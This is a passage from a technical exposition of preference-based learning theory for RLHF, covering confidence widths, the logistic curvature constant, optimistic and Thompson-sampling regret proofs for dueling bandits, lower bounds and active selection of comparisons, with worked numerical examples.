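| 100 pairs along (1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 pairs along (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 along (1, 0) and 100 along (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If the width is 2, the learner can estimate the weight on detail to within 0.2 from the first 100 labels, while its estimate of the weight on warmth could still be off by 2. Another 9,900 labels of the same kind would not improve the estimate for warmth, but 100 comparisons between responses that differ in both features would, because the learner can subtract the known effect of detail.

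The fitted weight on warmth in the second and third rows is exactly zero because the labels do not depend on warmth and the penalty is smallest at zero. Someone looking only at θ̂ might conclude that the judge does not care about warmth.

Missing data in one direction of feature space does no harm if no decision depends on that direction. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both responses, so comparing them gives no information about its weight, and the uncertainty about each response's reward grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The uncertainty about the difference between the rewards stays bounded, and the choice depends only on that difference. Their algorithm therefore subtracts a common reference vector from all features before it computes uncertainty.

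If every response has its own separate weight, the same reasoning gives a condition on the graph that links two responses whenever the judge has compared them. The learner can estimate the difference in reward between any two responses if a chain of comparisons connects them. If the judge has compared only A with B and C with D, repeating those comparisons will not show whether A is better than C.

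### The curvature constant

V gives equal weight to comparisons with small and large reward differences, but a label is much less informative when the difference is large. The slope of the logistic function, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), measures how fast the win probability changes with the reward difference u. It also equals the statistical information that one label carries about u.

| Reward difference | Better response wins | Slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
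|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

A comparison at a reward difference of 5 carries about 1/38 as much information as one at 0. In 400 comparisons at a difference of 5, the worse response wins about 2.7 times on average. At a difference of 6 it would win about once, so the two differences are hard to tell apart from 400 comparisons.

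The curvature constant κ summarizes the worst case. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, define it as the largest value of 1/σ′ over all allowed actions and weights, so a large κ is bad. Li and colleagues do the same for pairs of responses. Saha, Verma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use κ for the smallest slope itself, so a small κ is bad; Zhu and colleagues call that quantity γ. In the first convention, which the rest of this section's formulas follow, rewards between 0 and R_max give

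κ = 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max).

That is about 5 for R_max = 1, 150 for R_max = 5 and 22,000 for R_max = 10.

The factor exponential in R_max enters through the width. The standard proof bounds the curvature from below by replacing the slope at every comparison with the smallest possible slope, 1/κ. This makes the width proportional to κ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with κ², which is about 22,600 at R_max = 5.

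*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the problem gets worse when a judge compares whole sequences of actions and every step earns a reward. R_max then grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, so κ grows exponentially with length. The paper instead has the judge compare two actions at a single step, assuming the best possible play afterwards, so the relevant range is that of a single choice. This requires the judge to foresee the best continuation, which is hard for a person who has read only half an essay.

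### From κ to √κ

The standard proof combines the smallest possible slope with the largest possible noise, but the two never occur at the same comparison. The variance of a label is exactly the slope, σ′(u), so a label from a lopsided comparison is uninformative but also nearly noiseless. If all n comparisons have slope 1/κ, the total noise is about √(n/κ) and the total curvature is n/κ, so the error is about √(κ/n). The standard proof instead uses noise of about √n/2 and gets an error proportional to κ/√n.

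Das and colleagues turn this into a usable bound by weighting each comparison by its own slope:

H = λI + Σ_s σ′(⟨θ̂, z_s⟩) z_s z_sᵀ.

In the norm of H, the width no longer contains κ and grows only polynomially with the cap on θ. Since H is at least V/κ (for a suitable λ), ‖z‖ in the norm of H⁻¹ is at most √κ times ‖z‖ in the norm of V⁻¹. If most comparisons are close, H is nearly V/4 and the dependence on κ almost disappears.

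H uses slopes at the estimated weights, and these may differ from the true slopes. The logistic function is self-concordant, meaning that its slope changes by at most a factor of e when the reward difference changes by 1. An estimate within 1 of the true reward difference on every pair therefore gives slopes within a factor of e of the true ones. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) uses an initial exploration phase to reach that accuracy. The proven length of this phase is proportional to κ and also contains the constant 336², about 113,000, before any factors for the dimension or the number of rounds.

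Faury and colleagues compare three bounds for logistic bandits, in which each action succeeds or fails and there is no second action to beat:

| Algorithm | Regret after T rounds, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| GLM-UCB (2010) | κ · d · √T · (log T)^1.5 |
| Logistic-UCB-1 (2020) | √κ · d · √T · log T |
| Logistic-UCB-2 (2020) | d · √T · log T + κ · d² · (log T)² |

The third bound moves κ into a term that hardly grows with T, but this helps only when T is large. Faury and colleagues put κ at about 1,000 for an advertisement that one person in a thousand clicks. With that κ, ten features and equal constants in the two bounds, the third bound is smaller than the second only after about 30 million rounds.

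These results carry over to RLHF only partly. Faury and colleagues measure regret in lost clicks, so when two actions both succeed almost every time, the learner cannot easily tell them apart, but confusing them adds almost no regret. In RLHF theorems where regret is measured in reward, the same confusion can add a lot of regret, because two responses can both have win rates near one and still differ substantially in reward. The regret bound of Li and colleagues for a deployed model, d√(κT), improves on an earlier dκ√T but is still exponential in R_max. Chen and colleagues observe that this exponential dependence is most harmful on questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are heavily skewed, and they designed an algorithm to avoid it.

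### Refitting and one-pass estimation

The usual online procedure adds each new comparison to the dataset and refits the reward on all the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward step of online RLHF this way. The likelihood has no closed-form maximum, so each fit takes repeated passes over the data. According to Li and colleagues, round t requires on the order of t·log t gradient computations and storage proportional to t.

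How much a faster estimator helps depends on how often the reward model is refit. Refitting after each of 30,000 labels means processing about 450 million comparisons, even with only one pass over the data per fit. Refitting 20 times at equal intervals reduces that to 315,000. A faster estimator would therefore greatly help a system that learns from every user click, but would do little for a laboratory that retrains its reward model weekly.

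Li and colleagues avoid the stored data by keeping only the current weights θ_t and a matrix H_t. The matrix summarizes how sharply the past labels constrain each direction. For a new comparison with feature difference z and label y, the update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + c·H̃⁻¹·(y − σ(⟨θ_t, z⟩))·z, where H̃ = H_t + c·σ′(⟨θ_t, z⟩)·z zᵀ,

and c is a step size. If the new weights exceed the cap B, the algorithm projects them back. It then adds the new comparison to H_t, weighted by its slope at the new weights, and discards the label. The work per round does not grow with t.

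In the example with detail and warmth, suppose the weight on detail has settled at 1 after 100 comparisons, and let c = 1. One more win for the more detailed response raises that weight by 0.013. A first win for a warmer response raises the weight on warmth from 0 to 0.4. A new comparison changes a weight more when the estimator has less data about it.

The theorem gives a width of order √d·(log(t/δ))² in the norm of H_t. Li and colleagues present this as a √κ improvement over maximum likelihood, but the gain comes from weighting comparisons by their slopes, which Das and colleagues also do with full refitting. Li and colleagues state that the two methods have the same guarantee for actively chosen data, so the advantage of the one-pass method is its speed.

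The theorem also requires a very large λ. With B and the length of the features both capped at 1 and d = 4,096, the formula gives a λ of about 1.1 million. 30,000 comparisons can add at most 30,000 to H in any direction, so the data would barely affect the estimate. The experiments use a different λ, which changes during training, and approximate H instead of storing its 17 million entries.

In the test with 6,400 comparisons, the resulting method worked about as well as refitting and took less than a third of the time:

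| Model and selection | Refitting: accuracy, time | One pass: accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, random | 69.51%, 4,876 s | 68.97%, 1,456 s |
| Llama 3 8B, active | 69.82%, 4,982 s | 70.43%, 1,489 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 67.36%, 4,653 s | 66.80%, 1,312 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, active | 67.25%, 4,701 s | 67.11%, 1,325 s |

The accuracies vary by 0.3 to 0.6 points between runs, so most of the differences in accuracy mean little.

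### Uncertainty for neural reward models

Training a real reward model usually updates all its layers, so its features change and there is no fixed φ from which to build V. One solution is to compute uncertainty from a frozen copy of the network. Zhang and colleagues average the last-layer activations over the tokens of a response, compress them with a fixed random projection and build V from the differences between paired responses. They update V⁻¹ directly after each comparison, which takes much less computation than inverting V again.

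The width from the theorem is cumbersome to compute, so the implementation replaces it with a constant divided by the median of ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} over recent comparisons. A typical pair then gets about the same bonus in round 10 as in round 10,000, although the theoretical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The bonus still ranks pairs by uncertainty, but it no longer estimates how wrong the reward could be.

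Verma and colleagues' neural reward model uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, computed once at initialization, as its features. They justify this choice by the fact that a very wide network stays close to its linear approximation during training. V then has a row and a column for every weight in the network. For a model with eight billion weights, V would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the method is impractical for large reward models without drastic compression.

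An ensemble estimates uncertainty without the matrix. The developer puts several small output networks, called reward heads, on top of shared frozen features. Each head starts from different random weights, is penalized for moving away from them, and trains on its own resampled copy of the labels. The heads' predictions converge where data are plentiful and keep their initial differences elsewhere. The developer uses the spread of the predictions for a pair as the measure of uncertainty.

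For linear heads, the spread approximates ‖z‖ in the norm of H⁻¹ if the starting weights have variance 1/λ. After the 100 comparisons on detail, with a true difference of 1, the heads' predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 for a pair that differs in detail and 1 for a pair that differs in warmth. If the heads are nonlinear, the spread is a heuristic without this guarantee. With only ten heads, the estimated spread is off by about a quarter.

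Frozen features limit both methods. If two responses have the same features, z is zero and every head gives them the same reward. The computed uncertainty about their difference is then zero, even if a judge would strongly prefer one of them.

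## How optimism yields a regret bound

An optimistic learner assigns each action the highest reward consistent with the data and picks the action with the highest assigned reward. If that action is as good as estimated, the round adds no regret. If it is worse, the learner must have been uncertain about its reward, and observing the result reduces that uncertainty. Regret proofs bound the total by showing that a round can add a lot of regret only if the learner was very uncertain about its choice, and that this can happen only a limited number of times.

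The argument is easiest to follow in a linear bandit without duels, where the learner picks one action per round and sees its reward plus noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) tightened the confidence sets that the modern version, OFUL, uses. Course notes such as Harvard's *LinUCB* and UCSB's *Lecture 8* give the proof in much the same steps as below.

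### The proof for one linear bandit

Action a has a feature list φ(a) of length at most 1 and a reward of ⟨θ∗, φ(a)⟩. Let V_t be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all actions chosen before round t, and write u_t(a) for ‖φ(a)‖ in the norm of V_t⁻¹, the uncertainty about a. The confidence set guarantees, with high probability and in every round, that the estimated reward of each action is within w·u_t(a) of the truth, where w is the width. The optimistic value of an action is therefore

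U_t(a) = ⟨θ̂_t, φ(a)⟩ + w·u_t(a),

and the second term is the exploration bonus. The learner picks the action a_t with the largest U_t.

Since the bonus covers any error in the estimate, the optimistic value of the best action a∗ is at least its true reward. The chosen action has the largest optimistic value of all, so U_t(a_t) is also at least the true reward of a∗. And U_t(a_t) can exceed the true reward of a_t by at most 2w·u_t(a_t), half of it from the bonus and half from the error. Hence

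gap_t = ⟨θ∗, φ(a∗)⟩ − ⟨θ∗, φ(a_t)⟩ ≤ U_t(a_t) − ⟨θ∗, φ(a_t)⟩ ≤ 2w·u_t(a_t).

The right-hand side now depends only on the learner's uncertainty about the action it chose, and the learner is about to reduce that uncertainty. It no longer includes the best action, which the learner does not know and may never have tried.

To see by how much, look at the determinant of V. Choosing a_t multiplies it by exactly 1 + u_t(a_t)². But the determinant cannot grow fast: after T rounds it is at most (1 + T/d)^d, because each round adds at most 1 to the sum of the diagonal entries. Taking logarithms gives

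Σ_t log(1 + u_t(a_t)²) ≤ d·log(1 + T/d).

No uncertainty here exceeds 1, and for such values u² is at most 2·log(1 + u²). The squared uncertainties therefore add up to at most 2d·log(1 + T/d), however the learner chooses. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

regret ≤ 2w·Σ_t u_t(a_t) ≤ 2w·√(2dT·log(1 + T/d)).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width w is of order √d and the bound on total regret is of order d√T. One factor of √d comes from estimating d weights at once, and the other comes from the d directions in which the learner can be uncertain.

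### The first five rounds of an example

Suppose three actions have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6), and the true weights are (0.6, 0.5). The true rewards are then 0.60, 0.50 and 0.78. To keep the arithmetic simple, let w = 1 and let every observed reward equal the true one, though the learner does not use this fact.

| Round | U(A) | U(B) | U(C) | Choice | Actual gap | Bound on the gap |
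|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.06 | C | 0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.09 | C | 0 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.09 | B | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.09 | C | 0 | 1.00 |

The first round is a tie, and the learner picks A. By round 4 it has tried C twice and estimates its reward at 0.551, against 0.275 for B. But the uncertainty is 0.834 for B and only 0.537 for C, so B has the higher sum of estimate and uncertainty. The learner tries B, loses 0.28, and goes back to C. The determinant rises from 1 to 10 over the five rounds.

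A greedy learner picks the option with the highest estimated reward and ignores uncertainty. After one reward from A, it estimates 0.30 for A, 0 for B and 0.24 for C, so it picks A again. More rewards from A give it no information about the second weight, and its estimate for C stays at 0.8 times its estimate for A, so it never switches. It loses 0.18 per round, or 1,800 over 10,000 rounds.

The optimistic learner's actual regret was 0.46, while the bounds on the five gaps add up to 7.59. Such slack is normal because the proof assumes that in every round the estimate was wrong by as much as the confidence set permits, and in the worst direction.

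### Why a pair is harder to choose

With duels, V accumulates zzᵀ, where z is again the difference between the features of the two responses. If the learner applies the optimistic rule to each response separately, it picks the same response twice, and comparing a response with itself reveals nothing. Picking the two highest-ranked responses may not help either. If they are paraphrases of each other, z is almost zero, V hardly changes, and the same pair can rank highest again in the next round. The gap is still at most the uncertainty about the chosen responses, but comparing them no longer reduces that uncertainty.

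Saha fixes the argument with a rule called Maximum-Informative-Pair. The learner first finds the plausible winners, the responses that might still be the best. A response is plausible if, against every other response, its estimated reward advantage plus w times the uncertainty about that advantage is positive. The learner then compares the two plausible winners whose reward difference is most uncertain.

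Here is why this works. The best response a∗ is always plausible, as long as the confidence set holds. Let a_t be one of the two responses chosen. It is plausible too, so the estimate can rank a∗ above it by at most w times the uncertainty about the pair (a∗, a_t), and the estimation error can add the same amount again. The learner could have compared a∗ with a_t, but it picked the pair with the largest uncertainty. So

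r∗(a∗) − r∗(a_t) ≤ 2w·‖φ(a∗) − φ(a_t)‖ ≤ 2w·‖φ(a_t) − φ(b_t)‖,

with both norms taken in V⁻¹. The same holds for b_t, the other response. The gap of the round is again at most 2w times an uncertainty that the label is about to reduce, and the determinant argument goes through with z in place of φ. The regret is again of order d√T, multiplied by the curvature constant κ, in the convention where a large κ is bad.

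Given three responses, A, B and C, and no data, a learner following this rule would first compare A with B, because their features are furthest apart. The best response, C, is not in the pair, and the regret for that round is 0.23, the average of the gaps of A and B. As labels come in, the set of plausible winners shrinks until the learner compares the best response with itself and incurs no further regret.

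Saha's other algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, removes a factor of √d when each prompt has a finite number K of responses. The width w contains √d because past labels have influenced which pairs the learner compares, so the confidence set must cover every direction at once. The staged algorithm sorts comparisons into groups so that, within a group, the choice of pairs does not depend on the group's own labels. It can then bound the error for each pair of responses separately, with a factor of √(log K) instead of √d, and the regret becomes √(dT·log K). For a model with 10^470 possible responses, √(log K) is about 33, less than the √d of 64 for a reward model with 4,096 features. But the algorithm works through the responses one by one, which is a computational problem when K is this large.

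Maximum-Informative-Pair has the same difficulty when it builds the set of plausible winners. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) describes a variant called MaxPairUCB that skips the elimination step. It maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a multiple of the uncertainty about their difference. This balances quality against information in a single formula, but the algorithm must still search over pairs.

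### A greedy policy and an exploring one

Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is greedy, maximizing the estimated reward minus the KL penalty, with no bonus. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, is chosen to maximize the uncertainty about how it differs from the main policy, measured as the V⁻¹-norm of the difference between the two policies' average response features. To limit how far the enhancer can move from the main policy, they require β times its KL divergence from that policy to be at most w times this uncertainty.

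This limit does for policies what plausibility does for single responses. Write π¹ for the main policy. Since π¹ is optimal for the estimated reward, the gap satisfies

J(π∗) − J(π¹) ≤ w·(uncertainty of π∗ relative to π¹) − β·KL(π∗‖π¹).

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so π∗ is within the limit. The enhancer is the most uncertain policy within the limit, so the main policy's gap is at most w times the enhancer's uncertainty relative to the main policy. The labels then reduce this uncertainty.

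Only the main policy's gap counts toward the regret, so the enhancer can write poor responses without adding to it. In the earlier example, where only the weight on warmth was still unknown, the enhancer would change the warmth of its responses. Making them colder would work as well as making them warmer, because the uncertainty depends on the size of the change and not its direction. This is a looser sense of optimism than in the linear bandit, since the learner looks for disagreement among the policies that could still be optimal instead of favoring responses that could be good.

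Xiong and colleagues prove that, with about d·log d rounds of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, the main policy from at least one round has a suboptimality gap of at most ε with high probability. Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function. A validation set is used to find that policy. For d = 1,000, the theorem requires about 9,100 rounds, which would take 175 years at one round a week.

Nobody can compute the enhancer exactly for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues list substitutes. Anthropic paired models from different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. All of these methods make the two responses differ while keeping the policies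 close, but the proof also requires choosing responses that target the reward model's uncertainty, which none of them does.

### Thompson sampling and the feel-good tilt

A learner can also explore by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior, which gives more weight to functions that fit the data. In each round, the learner draws one function at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. The learner tries uncertain actions because some of the drawn functions overestimate their rewards. Thompson sampling often does better than explicit bonuses in practice, but it can fail badly in the worst case.

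*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and N candidate reward functions. Action 1 is worth 0.5 under all of them. Action 2 is worth 1 under the true function and at most 0.4 under the other N − 1. The learner takes action 1 unless it draws the true function. The reward from action 1 fits all N functions equally well, so the posterior does not change. With N = 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the learner has still not tried action 2 after 1,000 rounds.

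Zhang's remedy is to tilt the posterior toward reward functions that predict high rewards. Each round multiplies a function's weight by exp(λ·m), where m is the highest reward it assigns to any action for that round's prompt. In the example, m is 1 for the true function and 0.5 for all the others. With λ = 1/√T and T = 10,000, the odds in favor of the true function grow by 0.5% per round, and the median time until the learner first tries action 2 falls from 693 rounds to about 300. The tilt serves the same purpose as the exploration bonus, but the learner applies it to whole reward functions instead of individual actions.

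For duels, Li, Zhao and Gu draw two reward functions independently and compare the responses that each scores highest. The two draws tend to disagree where data are scarce, which makes the comparison informative without a separate rule for choosing informative pairs, and they lead to the same response where data are plentiful. The tilt also has to change, because labels reveal only differences in reward. It now favors functions under which some response would have beaten the past opponent by a wide margin. Subtracting the opponent's reward removes a term that the proof could not otherwise control. The expected regret, counting both responses, is of order d√T.

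Li, Zhao and Gu tested the method in simulations with 5 to 15 features, 32 responses and 2,500 rounds. It had much lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair, MaxPairUCB and a third method, even after they had tuned those three methods for the task. It also did well without the tilt, which the proof needs, so either these random problems contain nothing like Zhang's trap, or two independent draws explore enough on their own. They suspect the second explanation but leave the analysis open.

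The method saves computation because the learner draws two samples from the posterior and performs one maximization for each, instead of searching over pairs. In a rough version that uses an ensemble of reward heads, the learner chooses two heads at random and takes the response that each scores highest among a set of sampled responses.

### Lower bounds and margins

No algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant multiple of d√T on every linear problem. Li, Zhao and Gu prove this for duels in which the features of the available responses fill the unit ball, once T exceeds a multiple of d². Each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so the squares of its d features average at most 1/d. After T rounds the learner therefore has about T/d units of information about each weight and cannot detect weights smaller than √(d/T). If every true weight is plus or minus that size, any learner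 gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong. The best response has a reward equal to the length of θ∗, which is √d·√(d/T) = d/√T. The learner loses a fixed fraction of this reward in every round, so its regret over T rounds is at least a constant multiple of d√T.

Saha's lower bound, √(dT), comes from a reduction that uses a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary linear bandit whose noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail. Whenever the algorithm proposes a pair, we play both actions and report the one with the higher noisy reward as the winner. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so the labels obey the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The dueling algorithm therefore solves the bandit problem in twice as many rounds, and the lower bound that Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved for linear bandits in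 *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* applies to it too. The two lower bounds are consistent because Saha's upper bound of √(dT·log K) is for K responses, and covering the unit ball takes a number of responses exponential in d, which turns √(dT·log K) into d√T.

Saha also shows that letting the judge choose the best of q responses instead of two does not improve the worst-case rate.

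In the hard problems behind these bounds, the choice of action makes little difference to the reward. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) points out that the classic proof for the unit ball uses only weights very close to zero, and that a problem's difficulty depends on the size of the weights. Optimism is also not the only way to reach the best rate. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) matches the lower bound for actions on the unit sphere with a policy that alternates between exploration and exploitation.

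Regret grows far more slowly if the problem has a positive margin Δ. Each nonzero gap is then at most gap²/Δ, and the proof has already bounded the sum of the squared gaps:

regret ≤ (1/Δ)·Σ_t gap_t² ≤ (4w²/Δ)·2d·log(1 + T/d).

Apart from logarithms this is of order d²/Δ, like the bound of Ji and colleagues, with no √T. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.1 it comes to 1,000 before constants and logarithms, a total that d√T passes after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds d√T stands at 10,000. When the K responses have no features in common, Li, Zhao and Gu cite a bound of order K·log T/Δ for an older dueling algorithm. (The KL penalty also produces logarithmic regret, without any margin.)

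The margin must hold on every prompt, so one prompt with two nearly equal top responses makes the bound useless. *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) relaxes this requirement for OFUL by setting a threshold on the gap. Rounds with gaps above the threshold contribute a total regret inversely proportional to the threshold. Each remaining round contributes at most the threshold, which is a small loss when two responses are almost equally good.

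### How many comparisons the bound asks for

Dividing d√T by T gives an average gap of d/√T. With d = 1,000 features and rewards between 0 and 1, an average gap of 0.1 requires

T = (1,000/0.1)² = 10^8 comparisons.

Halving the target gap or doubling d quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With 4,096 features, it rises to 1.7 billion. Meta used about 2.9 million comparisons for Llama 2, according to figures from Xiong and colleagues. With that many comparisons and d = 1,000, the formula gives an average gap of 0.59, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

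These figures leave out constants and logarithms. *Meta-learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2020) quotes the regret bound for OFUL in full:

4·√(T·d·ℓ) · ( S√λ + R·√(2·log(1/δ) + d·ℓ) ), with ℓ = log(1 + TL/(λd)).

Here S and L limit the size of the weights and features, and R is the size of the noise. With S, L, R and λ set to 1 and δ set to 0.05, the bound on the average gap falls to 0.1 only after about 670 billion rounds, even for a learner that sees rewards directly. Learning from duels adds the curvature constant, which enters the theorem of Xiong and colleagues as 1/γ². This is a factor of 26 even when the length of θ∗ is at most 1.

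The lower bound shows that part of this requirement is unavoidable. With 10^8 comparisons and 1,000 features, weights of ±0.003 are too small to detect, but they add up to a best reward of about 0.1. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an average gap far below 0.1 on every such problem. The remaining factor of several thousand comes from slack in the upper bound and need not apply to actual loops. The dependence on d also suggests when fewer comparisons could suffice. If only 20 of the 1,000 feature directions mattered and the learner knew which, 40,000 comparisons would be enough, again before constants.

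### Reward classes without a matrix

When the reward is not linear, there is no matrix V, but the learner can still keep every reward function in its class that fits the past labels about as well as the best one does. Its uncertainty about a new pair is the largest disagreement between any two of these functions over the pair's reward difference, and the optimistic choice assumes the most favorable function. This is enough to bound the regret in a single round. Bounding the total regret also requires a replacement for the determinant argument, to show that the disagreement cannot stay large forever.

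The eluder dimension supplies one. Call a new comparison a surprise at scale ε if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though their squared differences on all earlier comparisons add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each is a surprise given those before it, all at the same scale ε′ ≥ ε. If the class contains N functions and has eluder dimension d_E, the optimism argument gives regret of order √(d_E·T·log N). For linear rewards, d_E is about d and a quantity of order d replaces log N, so the bound is again of order d√T.

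Xiong and colleagues describe the same idea as the ratio of the error on a new comparison to the error on the old ones. For the linear case, they also quote a limit on how many times the uncertainty about the chosen pair can be large. With ten features and λ = 1, it can exceed 0.5 at most 229 times, however long the loop runs.

For some classes the eluder dimension is very large. Suppose exactly one response is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and any response could be the good one. Learning that one response is worth 0 reveals almost nothing about the rest, so each untried response could still be the good one, and d_E is about as large as the number of responses. No algorithm can do well here, because it has to try the responses one at a time. A single artificial neuron can come close to this. If its output is zero unless the features point in nearly the same direction as its weights, then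 any of the well-separated directions could be the one that gives a nonzero output, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with d. A small eluder dimension is therefore a strong assumption to make about a neural reward model.

### Regression in place of confidence sets

Even with a small eluder dimension, the optimistic choice can be hard to compute, because searching over every function that fits the data is intractable for most rich classes. Saha and Krishnamurthy replace this confidence set with ordinary regression. Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, needs only a method that predicts the outcome of each duel from earlier duels and has low total squared error compared with the best function in the class.

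In each round the predictions fill a table Ŷ with one row and one column for each of the K responses. An entry is 1 if the row response is sure to win, −1 if it is sure to lose, and 0 for an even match. The algorithm then looks for a distribution p over responses such that, for every response i,

Σ_b Ŷ[i, b]·p[b] + 2/(γ·p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

In this formula, γ is a setting that controls exploration, not the slope from Xiong and colleagues' theorem. The algorithm draws both responses independently from p and passes the label to the regression method.

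The sum measures how much response i is predicted to beat a response drawn from p. The condition keeps this small for every i, so no single response does much better than p. It also requires p to give every response some probability, with a lower minimum for responses that look worse. With ten responses and γ = 1,000, a response that ties with p must have a probability of at least 4%, and one that wins only 40% of the time must have at least 0.8%. Without a bonus or a confidence set, the algorithm still achieves regret of order √(K·T·E), where E is the excess squared error of the regression over T rounds. For a finite class of N functions, E is about log N.

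The algorithm doesn't need a reward function either, since the table may contain cycles. Saha and Krishnamurthy measure each round's regret against the opponent that does best against the learner's distribution, which is a stricter standard than a fixed best response. They also show how to be optimistic when the learner does have confidence intervals. The learner raises every response's estimated chance of winning by the uncertainty, treats the two places in the duel as two players, and picks a joint distribution from which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed response. The round's regret is again at most the uncertainty about the pair the learner compares.

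MinMaxDB relies on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy give an example of what goes wrong without it. Response A always beats B, A and C are evenly matched, and B beats C very slightly more than half the time. That slight edge determines how close C is to being unbeatable, and only comparisons between B and C reveal it. Each of these comparisons adds to the learner's regret because B always loses to A. Efficient algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits estimate every policy's regret precisely enough to detect such an edge, but doing so in a duel makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to T. The example rules out that style of proof but does not rule out other algorithms.

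For language models the obstacle is K, because the regret bound grows with √K and the algorithm must solve a problem with K constraints in every round. The regression method must also work online, predicting well on any sequence of prompts and pairs as they arrive, which ordinary training on a dataset does not guarantee. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) addresses both problems. Its algorithm handles continuous action spaces and general preferences, and it uses offline regression, which fits a function to data already collected. The regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. For linear rewards on the unit ball, this would fall below the lower bound of Li, Zhao and Gu, so either d means different things in the two results or the √(dT) bound omits a factor for the size of the function class.

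## Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer preparing a training run often has more freedom than the learner in the regret theorems, because the developer owns the list of prompts and can choose which ones go to the judge. Only labelers see the responses, so a bad response does no harm, but labels are scarce. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, cite the 40 labelers and more than 100,000 labeled examples behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and expect costs to grow, especially where labels must come from experts. The goal is then to use T labels to make the final policy's gap as small as possible.

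Optimism is a poor fit for this problem. An optimistic learner weighs a response's estimated reward as well as its uncertainty, to keep regret low during learning. If that regret doesn't matter, the learner should consider only uncertainty and compare the two responses whose reward difference is most uncertain.

Uncertainty is also useful for choosing prompts. The uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses is well defined on every prompt, so the learner can compare it across prompts. Labels can't identify the most promising prompt, because rewards on different prompts are not comparable.

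### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues turn this rule into an algorithm called Active Preference Optimization (APO). It assumes a linear reward and measures uncertainty with H, the matrix that weights each past comparison by the slope of the logistic function. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂_t to all labels so far by maximum likelihood, with the length of θ capped at S.
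2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)‖ in the norm of H⁻¹.
3. Pick the prompt whose pair has the largest value, and ask the judge to compare that pair.
4. Add the comparison to H.

After T labels, APO averages the T estimates. The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under that average.

To bound the gap on a prompt, let z be the feature difference between the best response and the policy's choice. The averaged estimate ranks the policy's choice at least as high as the best response, so the true gap ⟨θ∗, z⟩ is at most the average over rounds of ⟨θ∗ − θ̂_t, z⟩. In each round, this error is at most the width of the confidence set times the uncertainty about z. APO searched every prompt and every pair, so the uncertainty about z is no larger than the uncertainty about the pair it chose. The determinant argument then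 bounds the sum of the chosen uncertainties. Leaving out logarithms and a factor of S^1.5, the result is

gap on the worst prompt ≤ C·d·√(κ/T),

where κ is the curvature constant, in the convention where a large κ is bad. The bound holds even for prompts that the judge never saw.

APO can waste labels on two bad responses if it is very uncertain which is worse. A more general version, which does not require rewards to be linear, avoids this by discarding responses that the data have ruled out as best. It queries the most uncertain pair of remaining responses and drops a prompt once only one response is left. Its bound is also of order 1/√T, but for Bradley–Terry rewards it is looser than APO's by a factor of √κ.

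### When random prompts fail

Das and colleagues motivate APO with an example of an exceptional prompt that random sampling misses. Ten prompts are enough to show the idea. Each has two responses, described by two features, detail and caution, with true weights of 1 and 1.73. The better response is simply more detailed on nine of the prompts, but less detailed and more cautious on the tenth.

| | Nine ordinary prompts | Tenth prompt |
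|---|---|---|
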